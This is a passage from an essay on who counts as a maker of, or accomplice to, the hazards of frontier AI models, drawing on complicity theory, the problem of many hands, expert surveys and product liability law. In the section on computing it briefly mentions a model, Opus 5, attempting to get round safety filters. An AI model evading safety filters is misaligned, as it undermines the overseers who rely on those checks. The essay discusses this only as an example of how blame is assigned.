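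"Create" may be another such verb. If so, D created the model and Ash only helped D create it, however much the chips mattered. Several parties can still create something together, as several builders can build a house, but each has to do some of the building, and selling the bricks doesn't count.

Gardner and Kutz disagree most sharply about unnecessary help. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner says the lender replaced a burglary he didn't contribute to with one he did, and that removing the first doesn't cancel out adding the second. Kutz answers that someone can change which particular crime occurs without helping to cause it. Giving a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one replaces a green-shirted murder with a red-shirted one, but the shirt does not contribute to the killing.

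Ash's chips are more like the tools than the shirt, because D used them to train the model. The dispute matters more for Birch if its chips stayed in their boxes. Gardner treats help that has no effect as a failed attempt, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz requires only that the help could have contributed, so Birch could be complicit if it had the right state of mind. Even then, Birch would hardly be a maker of a model that its chips weren't used to train. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* agrees with Gardner that complicity requires causation and argues, against Kutz, that a causal requirement can handle outcomes with more causes than they needed.

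### Grading a contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) take a view closer to Kutz's on the unopened boxes. They judge a contribution by what people could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a backup assassin makes a potentially essential contribution even if the first assassin's gun works.

Lepora and Goodin grade contributions to a wrong. A contribution is more central if more of the likely routes to the wrong depend on it, and more proximate if fewer chance events and choices remain before the wrong occurs. It also matters whether anyone can undo the contribution. A chip seller can't take back chips it has delivered, whereas a cloud company can usually switch off its service. Lepora and Goodin also separate plan-makers, who help to write the plan, from plan-takers, who follow a plan that others wrote. A scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and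 one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay, are both complicit, but in very different roles.

The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A party is responsible to the extent that it acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing and knew that the project was wrong. Responsibility is a factor in both halves of the formula, so the author of the crawled book scores zero. Ash can score above zero even if it shares none of D's purposes, because the first half still counts. An investor who shares D's purposes scores on both halves. The formula only makes sense if the project is wrong, and nobody has a scale for badness or shared purpose. It is best read as a checklist that also shows which items can cancel the others.

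### Where the four tests come from

The four tests are control over design, specificity, knowledge and shared aim. Each reflects something that at least one of these writers thinks important, though none of them proposed the four as a set. A fair way to check a test is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor.

**Control over design** has the broadest support. Hart and Honoré look to the last person who chose freely, Gardner to the principal, and Lepora and Goodin to the plan-makers. All three accounts distinguish D from the foundry, which the numerical measures of causation couldn't do. Suppose Ash could sign either of two contracts with the same chips, price and information about the model. Under the first, Ash's staff help decide what abilities D trains into the model and what safeguards it adds, while under the second, D decides alone. If control matters, Ash is more answerable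 under the first contract.

Kutz would still hold Ash answerable under the second contract if it had joined the project. A strict consequentialist would care about Ash's control only to the extent that Ash could use it to change the result. These objections are good reasons not to treat a lack of control as a complete excuse. They are weaker objections to using control to decide who made the model, since someone can take part in a project, or fail to stop it, without making anything.

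**Knowledge** matters in nearly every account, though in different ways. Two cloud companies might rent D identical data centres, but D has shown only one of them test results suggesting that the model could help a novice make a weapon, and the other had no way to find out. Most people would expect more from the company that saw the results. In Barry and Øverland's examples, knowledge changes how people judge Sue when she removes the rock, but not when she pushes the cart. Gardner likewise allows that someone can kill by accident and without fault, so all three would deny that knowledge determines who did the harm. Kutz would doubt that knowledge is enough, because accomplices, on his account, also intend their part in what the other person does. Legal systems differ on whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose or need only know of it.

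The test also covers what a party should have found out. Lepora and Goodin limit this to facts that the party could have discovered and should have spent the time and effort to discover. This risks circularity, because a duty to investigate is part of the creator-level duty that the test is supposed to help assign. The test avoids this if it assumes only the ordinary checks that a careful firm makes before a large contract. A cloud company might then have to read what D publishes and ask what a very large job is for, but it wouldn't have to run its own weapons tests.

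**Shared aim** comes from the exception for acting in concert, from Kutz's joint plans and from the second half of Lepora and Goodin's formula. To isolate it, suppose two investors put the same sum into D on the same day, with the same information and no vote. One wants the model to exist and has agreed with D on a plan to build it. The other thinks the shares are cheap and intends to sell them within the month. Kutz would see an important difference. Barry would probably see a smaller one, because he holds the ten polluters responsible whether or not they acted together. For Lepora and Goodin, sharing the purpose increases blame but isn't necessary for it. Consequentialists would see no difference unless the investors' aims affected what they did next.

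**Specificity** has the weakest support. Suppose Ash can send D either chips from its catalogue or chips it designed for this model, and the two perform equally well. In both cases Ash knows the same things and cares equally little whether the model gets built. The custom design does not seem to make Ash much more answerable. Neither Gardner nor Kutz would give specificity much weight, since Gardner's burglar could use an ordinary crowbar and Larkin contributed only his presence on the street.

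Two arguments support the test. Hart and Honoré, like Halpern, treat what is normal as background, and catalogue sales are a very normal form of commerce. A custom order also requires the supplier to adjust its work to D's plan, which Lepora and Goodin count as a deeper involvement. In real cases, the other factors rarely stay fixed, because a firm that designs a part for one model usually learns about that model and may gain some say in it. Specificity is therefore useful mainly as evidence of knowledge and control, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

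### A regulator's version of the list

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reached a similar list by considering how to regulate banks and other companies that use AI agents. They argue that no single party understands the whole supply chain, so placing every obligation on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. They suggest allocating responsibility by each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while keeping the company that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, a cloud provider, funded the research.

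Knowledge and control appear on both lists. Reed and colleagues leave out specificity and shared aim, which is understandable because a regulator trying to prevent harm may not care what a supplier hoped for. They add the capacity to prevent harm, which none of the four tests covers. Gardner would have some sympathy with this addition, since he thinks failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, although people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's.

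But the capacity to prevent a hazard would be a poor test of who created it. A government that could ban D's training run and a hacker who could sabotage the data centre both have this capacity, but that doesn't make them creators of the hazard. Capacity is more useful for deciding what a party should do once it has a duty. A cloud company that can pause a training run may owe the public more than a metal supplier that can't, even if both are equally removed from the model's design.

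Like the walker's duty, any test based on knowledge rewards ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its systems closely can add to the evidence against itself. Counting what a party should have known reduces the advantage of not looking, but only if someone can later establish what a reasonable check would have found.

### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

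Many contributors to a frontier model could also claim that they are replaceable, and some would be right. Being replaceable lowers the expected harm of what they do. Suppose D's model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and there is a 60% chance that Birch would supply the chips if Ash refused. The risk is then 1% if Ash sells and 0.6% if Ash refuses, so the sale adds 0.4 percentage points. It would add a full point if Ash were the only possible supplier, and nothing if Birch were certain to step in.

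Replaceability can even be a reason to contribute. Suppose Ash agrees to sell only if D lets outsiders test the model before release, and this halves the risk to 0.5%. Birch would impose no such condition. Selling is now slightly safer than refusing, which leaves a 0.6% risk.

The calculation depends on the replacement being as quick and as good, and people who use the excuse tend to assume that it would be. Someone else might have made Hinton's discoveries only years later, and a delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. When chips are scarce, Birch might have to turn away another developer to supply D, so Ash's refusal could still reduce the number of frontier models trained.

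Philosophers have also asked what follows when a single act seems to make no difference. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" describes a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each clearly does harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person causes a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction. He didn't extend this to cases with a sharp threshold, where an act either triggers the harm or does nothing.

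Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To identify the set, he looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If D's decision to train is fixed, that group is Ash and Birch, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. If D's decision is open too, the smallest group is D alone, which excludes both chip makers. Parfit's principle therefore rules out the excuse only after someone has decided whose choices to treat as given.

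Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that thresholds are less of a problem than they seem. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers a new batch. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if every purchase counted. A small investor could reason the same way about whether its money will be what lets D afford a larger cluster.

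Julia Nefsky replied that this doesn't cover every case. Sometimes there may be no single act that tips the balance, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Even where there is a tipping point, the expected harm may be too small to matter. She later proposed that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still have failed to happen because there were too few such acts. On that view, Ash helped if, when Ash agreed to sell, it was still possible that D would run short of chips. If Birch had a full warehouse and was certain to sell, Ash's help was superfluous. This seems about right as a measure of how much Ash helped, though Ash made the sale in either case.

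Gardner takes up that point with an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner accepts that the total number of arms deals might stay the same, but the dealer still has to justify his own. He can cite the deals he prevented as a justification only if he made his own in order to prevent them, which an ordinary arms dealer plainly did not. By this standard, Ash can cite the outside tests if it sold the chips partly to secure them, but not if it sold them for profit and only later found that the sale had made the world safer. A consequentialist would disagree, because the risk fell whatever Ash's reason for selling.

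The excuse is also weak because every supplier can offer it at once. If it removed responsibility, neither Ash nor Birch would have anything to answer for. Barry similarly objects that the ten polluters of the river do not all become immune from claims by Sally's family just because five would have been enough to cause the poisoning.

Replaceability is an even weaker excuse for staying silent. Another contractor would have built the footbridge if the winning bidder had pulled out, but that doesn't excuse the winner from putting up the warning sign. The rival would have taken on the duties along with the job. Similarly, if Birch had replaced Ash, Birch would have owed whatever a chip maker in that position owes. At most, the excuse affects whether Ash was wrong to sell. It doesn't cancel what Ash owes afterwards, and Birch has no reason to warn anyone about what only Ash has learned.

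### Risk without harm

Most of these theories began with cases of death, burglary and torture, where the harm had already happened. A frontier model may never cause a catastrophe, but the question of who caused the hazard still applies, because the hazard already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes adding to the risk of an outcome as a possible basis for legal responsibility, separate from causing the outcome.

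Lepora and Goodin's approach needs no adjustment, since they judge contributions before knowing whether the wrong will occur. Kutz's view also carries over well. He thinks causation matters when people choose general rules about which kinds of help to discourage, because those kinds tend to raise the risk of harm, but it need not be present in each case. Rules about who must warn the public have to work similarly, because a warning is useless if it comes only after the disaster.

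Gardner's theory is harder to apply, because someone can be an accomplice only to an actual wrong. Exposing people to a serious risk without telling them may be a wrong even if they come to no harm, but philosophers dispute whether risk alone wrongs anyone. A duty to disclose doesn't depend on the answer, just as the builder of a sound and useful bridge has to inspect its timber even though building it wronged nobody.

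The knowledge test changes most. Sue can see the cart and Bill, whereas D has only a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. If "informed" meant knowing the true probability, D's choice would not be informed, and under Hart and Honoré's rule responsibility would pass to the suppliers, who know even less. It makes more sense to count D as informed if it knows that the danger is serious and that nobody has measured it well. A supplier can know that much too, often by reading what the developer publishes, so it can't plead ignorance just because the size of the risk is uncertain.

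## Whether responsibility gets lost among many contributors

Most contributors to a frontier model have at least a partial excuse. Ash didn't design D's model, the foundry may never have heard of it, and many investors have no vote. If D can point to each of them in turn, nobody may be left to answer for the hazard. Political theorists studied this "problem of many hands" in governments before anyone applied it to computers, and much of what they concluded also applies to companies.

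### Blaming the leader, the group or the person

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that two common responses to the problem distort the idea of responsibility, one of which is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. According to anonymous student notes on the article (Wikisum's *Thompson*), he objected that leaders control their subordinates only imperfectly, so it is wrong to make them answer for everything those subordinates do. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson added that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" tends to suffer little for it, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often ends there.

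The other response is to blame the whole group. Everyone in it is then equally guilty or equally excused, so an engineer who argued for more testing gets the same verdict as the manager who overruled her. Thompson accepts fining or condemning an organisation but objects to doing only that, because individual members still bear the consequences and individual officials still have to carry out any reforms.

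Thompson prefers to hold individuals responsible under two criteria, which he restates in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The causal criterion requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome. He relaxes the but-for test, so an act still counts if it would have been necessary if no other sufficient act had been present. The volitional criterion requires that the person didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation only sets a threshold for responsibility, while the volitional criterion can also affect how responsible someone is.

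Thompson tests these criteria against excuses real officials have given. He rejects "somebody else would have done it" as a general excuse but is more open to "somebody else would have done worse". The student notes give his example of Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would have done more harm.

"It's not my job" can be a good excuse if the person's role is remote from the outcome. AI engineers have given interviewers much the same excuse about their own work. But an adviser isn't excused just because someone else made the final decision, because the adviser's responsibility depends largely on how much influence they had. Under this rule, an investor with a seat on D's board has a weaker excuse than one with the same number of shares and no access to the directors.

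Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even without foreseeing the particular mistake or which team would make it. If an oil company gives its crews strong incentives to finish a well quickly, its managers should expect some of them to cut corners on safety. Similarly, a cloud company that knows a developer is racing its rivals could expect hurried testing, even if it doesn't know which test the developer will skip.

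People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that all their choices were bad. Thompson borrows Aristotle's case of a ship's captain in a storm, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for that choice, though not for the storm. A developer that blames competition for an early release is in a similar position. It may not have been able to stop its rivals, but it could still decide what to tell the public about its own model.

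How easily we can identify who is responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. It may be impossible to find anyone who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but much easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. It is just as hard to find who caused "the dangers of AI", but probably only a few people made a specific decision such as not publishing a test result in March.

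Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their proper share of blame under this method, the damage from a financial crisis or a large oil spill can be out of proportion to anything those people did wrong. He proposes dealing with this gap before the next disaster, rather than concluding that someone else must be guilty.

### Naming overseers in advance

Many organisational disasters result from a badly designed organisation. Responsibility for the design is also hard to assign, because many people usually shaped it over many years, and those who knew about a defect often lacked the power to fix it. Thompson therefore wants organisations to make specific people responsible for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing its structure or recommending changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear that they are to blame, even if many others contributed to the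 failure.

Thompson uses the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what happens when nobody names individuals. The commission deliberately avoided assigning personal blame and cited general faults such as a "failure of imagination". Thompson complains that it used the passive voice, writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. That makes it hard to know which job to redesign. He has more praise for the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. It consisted mostly of independent experts and traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

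Overseers should be independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because much of the relevant knowledge comes from years inside an organisation and from friends who still work there. A safety executive at a frontier developer may see every test result but depend on the company for her salary, while an outside tester is more independent but sees only what the company shows it.

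The proposal is harder to apply to a supply chain than to a single firm. D can create an office to oversee its own tests, but neither D nor Ash has the authority to create one for the whole chain. A government could do so, or the parties could agree to it by contract, as some schemes for sharing duties propose. Until then, each overseer can see little beyond its own company.

### The same problem in computing

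Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into computing in 1996, when she warned that it and three other barriers were eroding accountability. The other three were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it, usually in the terms of use. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reconsiders all four for machine learning.

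Nissenbaum used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured or killed patients at six sites, to illustrate the harm that can follow when responsibility gets lost. Designers, engineers and programmers all contribute to such a system, and a fault may come from how the parts they made fit together.

All four barriers can affect frontier models. A developer could treat a dangerous ability it didn't intend as the equivalent of a bug. Blaming the computer is even easier when the computer appears to act by itself. People naturally describe Opus 5's attempts to get round safety filters, for example, as something the model did. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the people who trained the model and decided how much access to give it. Of the four barriers, only many hands depends on the number of contributors. A developer that built everything itself could still use the other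 three.

### Voids and fragmentation

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse because both can leave an injured person with no obvious place to complain. In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of the responsible people answer for different features of the outcome.

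Under both definitions, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and could have done otherwise, which here means they had an option less likely to contribute to it.

In their example of a void, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. The two likely places are Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each friend thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Whichever place a friend picks, the chance of missing the other is one half. They pick different places and don't meet. Each friend's choice helped cause the missed meeting, but neither had an option with a lower chance of causing it, so neither is responsible.

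One could fairly object that both friends are responsible for forgetting to agree on a place, but that objection concerns an earlier choice. People who know they may later need to coordinate can often avoid this problem by settling the details in advance.

To illustrate the fragmentation of responsibility, Braham and van Hees describe a university committee choosing between three candidates. Ben and Alice both study social choice, the theory of group decisions, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks a tied vote by voting for Ben. The committee members all took part in the same procedure, but they are responsible for different features of the result.

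| Committee member | Responsible for the appointment of a man? | Responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist? |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, who voted for Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Member who voted for Alice | No | Yes |
| Member who voted for Charlie | Yes | No |

The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie that Ben won. She could have made the appointment of a social choice theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. But she could not have done more to avoid the appointment of a man, because she voted for the only woman.

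Similarly, suppose D's tests show that its model is dangerous and D hides the results. An outside tester has seen them and is free to speak, but stays silent. Ash sold the chips and never saw any results. D is responsible for both the model's existence and the silence about its danger. Ash shares responsibility only for the model's existence, and the tester only for the silence. All three are therefore responsible for something, although a member of the public who asks who is responsible will get a complicated answer.

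Braham and van Hees's account is less helpful for separating responsibility for the model's design from responsibility for its existence. Suppose D leaves out an important safeguard, and Ash knew this was possible when it sold D the chips. The account makes Ash responsible for the missing safeguard as well as for the model, because refusing to sell would have removed any chance that Ash's chips contributed to an unsafe model. This seems too harsh on a company that had no say in the safeguards. The test of control over design is still needed to distinguish a party that omitted a safeguard from one that only sold to a party that might omit it.

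### A theorem about avoiding both

Braham and van Hees also prove that only a procedure with a dictator, one person who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do, can rule out both voids and fragmentation. The result applies to any decision with at least three possible outcomes, whether people decide by a vote or through a chain of separate choices.

No single company is a dictator over a frontier model. D can prevent a model from being built, but can't build one without chips and money. A chain of contributors that rules out voids must therefore allow some fragmentation. The theorem rules out only a guarantee against both problems. It doesn't show that either will occur in every case, and Braham and van Hees give an example in which neither does.

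They think it is better to accept fragmentation than a void. A void in a serious corporate disaster would let culpable managers escape blame and leave nobody with a reason to act differently next time. But fragmentation is opaque. If two people are responsible for different features of an outcome, deciding who is more responsible requires judging which features matter more, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute that judgement. D could argue that supplying the computing mattered more than choosing the training methods.

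This account can also make people answer for results they opposed. Braham and van Hees discuss Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won both states, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes in each. Nader's supporters could have lowered the chance of contributing to Bush's victory by voting for Gore, so on this account they share responsibility for it, even though most of them were far from Bush politically. Similarly, a contributor that supports the most cautious developer might have to answer for a model it would have preferred nobody to build.

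### When the group answers and its members don't

When no individual is responsible for a harm, some philosophers would hold the group itself responsible. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) describes the view that a group can be responsible for a harm even if its members are not, or not to the same degree.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's main argument for responsibility voids uses committees. Suppose three directors agree to release a model if, and only if, it is secure against hackers, its biological safeguards work, and staff can monitor it. They vote on each condition separately. Each director doubts that a different one is met and accepts the other two, so all three think the company should not release the model. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases it.

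Pettit holds that no member of the committee is responsible for a verdict they all opposed. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have blocked the result by voting against all three claims. They call the gap in responsibility a normative void, because it exists only if morality forbids tactical voting. The directors could also have changed the procedure when they saw what it produced.

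In a 2012 paper on climate change, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defined the problem of many hands as a morally troubling gap that occurs when a collective is responsible for something but none of its members is. One driver's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, and one driver can't prevent warming, but all emitters together cause it and could reduce it. A collective can therefore meet the conditions for responsibility even when no member does.

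That reasoning requires a collective that can act as one. *Being implicated* considers a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear his cries and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but none could have done it alone, so each can truthfully say that stopping would not have saved him unless someone else had stopped too. It still seems right to be indignant with them over his death, because if they had all responded properly, they would have found one another and saved him.

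It is less clear that the three of them form an entity that could itself be responsible. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people is not an additional entity with its own responsibility, although each person may be to blame for failing to act.

A frontier model's supply chain falls between a committee and the passers-by. Contracts connect neighbouring firms, but the firms have no shared procedure for making decisions, and many don't know the others exist. So there is little reason to treat the whole chain as a responsible group. D is a much better candidate, because it has directors, internal rules and a way of reaching decisions. D also controls the model's design, while no driver has a comparable position among the world's emitters, so the gap should be much smaller for frontier models than for climate change.

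### Whom experts hold responsible

If responsibility were getting lost among the contributors, one might expect experts to disagree widely about who has it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated responsibility only for risks they knew about.

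The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and they reached consensus on most of these ratings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most kinds of risk. The experts judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable but mostly gave them only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert explained the high score for developers by saying that "they decide the model design, structure, critical parameters", which is close to the test of control over design.

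The result for infrastructure providers is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe these providers' responsibility as "comparatively low", but also write that providers, deployers and users bear moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Both statements can be true if providers' responsibility is well below developers' but not near zero. The category is also very broad. It combines companies that supply computing with companies that supply data, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge have different responsibilities.

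The experts sometimes disagreed sharply. On the risk of discrimination by AI, one couldn't see how to hold an infrastructure provider responsible for anything without giving up privacy. Another considered providers highly responsible because they control which models and checking tools customers can get, and at what price. Saeri and colleagues think that such disagreements are mostly about values, including how much weight to give distant causes, and that more data would not settle them.

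The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users and affected stakeholders. They did not rate the responsibility of investors. Investment firms appear only as part of the finance sector, which the experts rated for its vulnerability. This omission does not show that the experts considered investors not responsible.

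The ratings also don't measure who created a hazard. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, and defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A regulator can score highly because it has the power and the duty to act, even if it contributed nothing to any model. A chip maker with great causal influence but little ability to make models safe could receive a middling score. The experts gave one score for the mixture, so nobody can separate its parts.

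Despite those limits, the study is decent evidence that responsibility does not generally get lost among many contributors. The experts could say who should act, and they agreed most about the developers. But they were volunteers who specialised in AI risk, and most came from North America or Europe, so other groups might answer differently. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may end up holding it. They would keep developers and governments primarily responsible and treat everyone else as an additional layer of protection.

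### What large companies acknowledge

A second study by much of the same team, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined what companies say in public. The team collected 539 documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded the relevant passages for the same 24 risks, and human reviewers checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

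Among the largest 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The averages for each role were as follows.

| Role | Companies among the largest 100 | Average number of risks acknowledged, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developer | 13 | 8.1 |
| Infrastructure provider | 25 | 4.7 |
| Specialised developer | 53 | 3.8 |
| Deployer | 96 | 3.0 |

A company can have several roles, so developers that also provide infrastructure may raise the average for infrastructure providers. The difference between developers and companies that only supply infrastructure is therefore probably larger than the table shows. Companies also varied a great deal within each role.

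The risks that developers acknowledged make them look less forthcoming than the totals do. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals or values. The experts had put dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help develop weapons, among the most severe risks, but only four of the largest 100 companies acknowledged them.

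Companies in roles that the experts judged more responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. But the chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by about 7 percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability that the experts gave its sector on a five-point scale. So these companies seem readier to mention dangers to their own industry than dangers they are supposed to address. That would make sense in annual reports, where companies mainly tell investors what could hurt the business.

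Acknowledging a risk is a very low standard of disclosure. A bank that mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks may only be worried about its own accounts, and naming a risk doesn't disclose anything about a particular model. A company may also manage a risk carefully without writing about it. Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 of the companies to correct omissions, but only 16 responded.

The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because none was publicly listed when the researchers chose the companies. The results therefore can't show whether the most important developers are candid. Anthropic, for example, has publicly acknowledged the weapons risk from Opus 5, and including such documents could raise the developers' average considerably.

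### Void, fragmentation or reluctance

Eleven of the listed developers discuss discrimination but only two mention misalignment, and reluctance is the most likely explanation. Ignorance is a poor explanation because these companies design models and employ people who understand the risks. The number of suppliers doesn't explain it well either, since a company doesn't need its chip maker's permission to write that AI systems can act against their designers' goals. Some developers may honestly believe that misalignment is not a serious risk for their products, but that would be a judgement they had made and could explain, so it wouldn't leave a gap in responsibility.

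Climate reporting also suggests that companies can disclose more than they volunteer. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. This is only weak evidence about AI, because emissions are much easier to measure than the danger of a model, but it shows that a reporting duty can change what companies do when voluntary reporting has been patchy.

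Fragmentation better describes the suppliers. Ash can't publish test results it has never seen, so its silence about them isn't the same failure as D's. It may still be reluctant to disclose what it does know, such as the size of an order or a customer's refusal to answer safety questions. Both fragmentation and reluctance could contribute to the low average for infrastructure providers, but the company documents can't show how much each matters.

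True voids probably occur in narrower circumstances. Suppose D's tests show that its model will sometimes reveal one harmless-looking step of a dangerous procedure, and a cloud company separately notices an unusual pattern of requests from a customer. Neither observation is alarming by itself, so each company reasonably believes it has nothing to report, but the two observations together would reveal a serious danger. Braham and van Hees call this kind of case an epistemic void, in which everyone has a false but justified belief and so nobody is responsible for the result.

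Such a void arises only if the parties' beliefs were justified, which depends on what each party had a duty to find out. If D must investigate its model's dangers, it can't rely on a belief formed without asking the cloud company about misuse. The cloud company might have a weaker duty to answer, as far as its customers' privacy allows. If both had fulfilled these duties and still missed the danger, it would be fair to say nobody was to blame for the missing warning. If D never asked, it is responsible for not asking, however many other companies helped to build the model.

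## When the law treats a supplier as a maker

Even when many parties share responsibility for a harm, a judge has to decide whether a particular supplier must pay. American courts can hold a supplier liable in two main ways. Product liability law can treat it as a maker because it made part of the product that caused the injury, and the law of aiding and abetting can treat it as a helper in someone else's wrong. Most of the leading cases concern asbestos, implants, guns and terrorism, and judges have only recently begun to apply these rules to AI.

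### Suppliers of parts

Courts often take the component parts doctrine from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. The seller of a part is liable if the part is defective and the defect causes harm. Even if the part is not defective, the seller can be liable if the seller substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

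Suppose a flaw in Ash's chips lets thieves copy D's model and use it to hurt someone. Ash could be liable for the faulty chips even if it had no influence over the model, though it would argue that the thieves' free choice ended its responsibility. If the chips have no defect and D trains a dangerous model on them, Ash is liable under this doctrine only if it took a substantial part in the integration.

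This limit protected DuPont in lawsuits over jaw implants. DuPont sold Teflon to a small company called Vitek, which used it in implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. The court didn't treat DuPont as a maker of the implants, even though DuPont knew what Vitek was making.

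Even suppliers that win such cases have to pay lawyers. Some stopped selling materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers. A broad liability rule for AI suppliers could similarly drive away companies that have done nothing wrong, although people who want fewer frontier models might welcome that.

Under the Restatement's commentary, a seller that simply designs a part to its buyer's specifications is not liable for substantial participation. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida about a chatbot, cites an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found that the seat maker had not substantially participated in integrating the seats into the cars. Liability therefore depends more on control over the finished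 product's design than on how closely a part is tailored to it. If Ash's staff helped D choose the model's abilities and safeguards, Ash would be much more exposed to liability than if it only made chips to D's order.

### Buyers who already know the danger

A supplier of raw material may know about a danger but have no contact with the people exposed to it. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court explained when such a supplier can rely on its buyer to warn them. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which made pipes from it. William Webb handled the pipes at work and developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

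The court held that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by meeting two conditions. It must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could feasibly warn people itself.

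Special Electric lost. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the evidence didn't establish that it knew about the particular danger of crocidolite, or that Special Electric had relied on it to warn anyone.

D normally knows more about its model than any supplier does, so by analogy Ash could usually leave the warning to D. That would not apply to a danger that only the supplier had noticed, such as a break-in at the data centre where D stores its model. A cloud company that had seen D conceal one bad test result would also struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on D to publish the next. The rule in *Webb* depends almost entirely on what the supplier and the buyer know. But a supplier can satisfy it by telling one company, which is much less than a creator-level disclosure duty requires.

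### Parts that others add

A company can also sell something harmless that becomes dangerous when the buyer adds a part from elsewhere. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court heard a case against makers of pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. They delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, but it needed asbestos insulation or parts to work, and the Navy added these later. Two veterans who served on the ships developed cancer and died. The makers argued that they had no duty to warn about asbestos they hadn't supplied.

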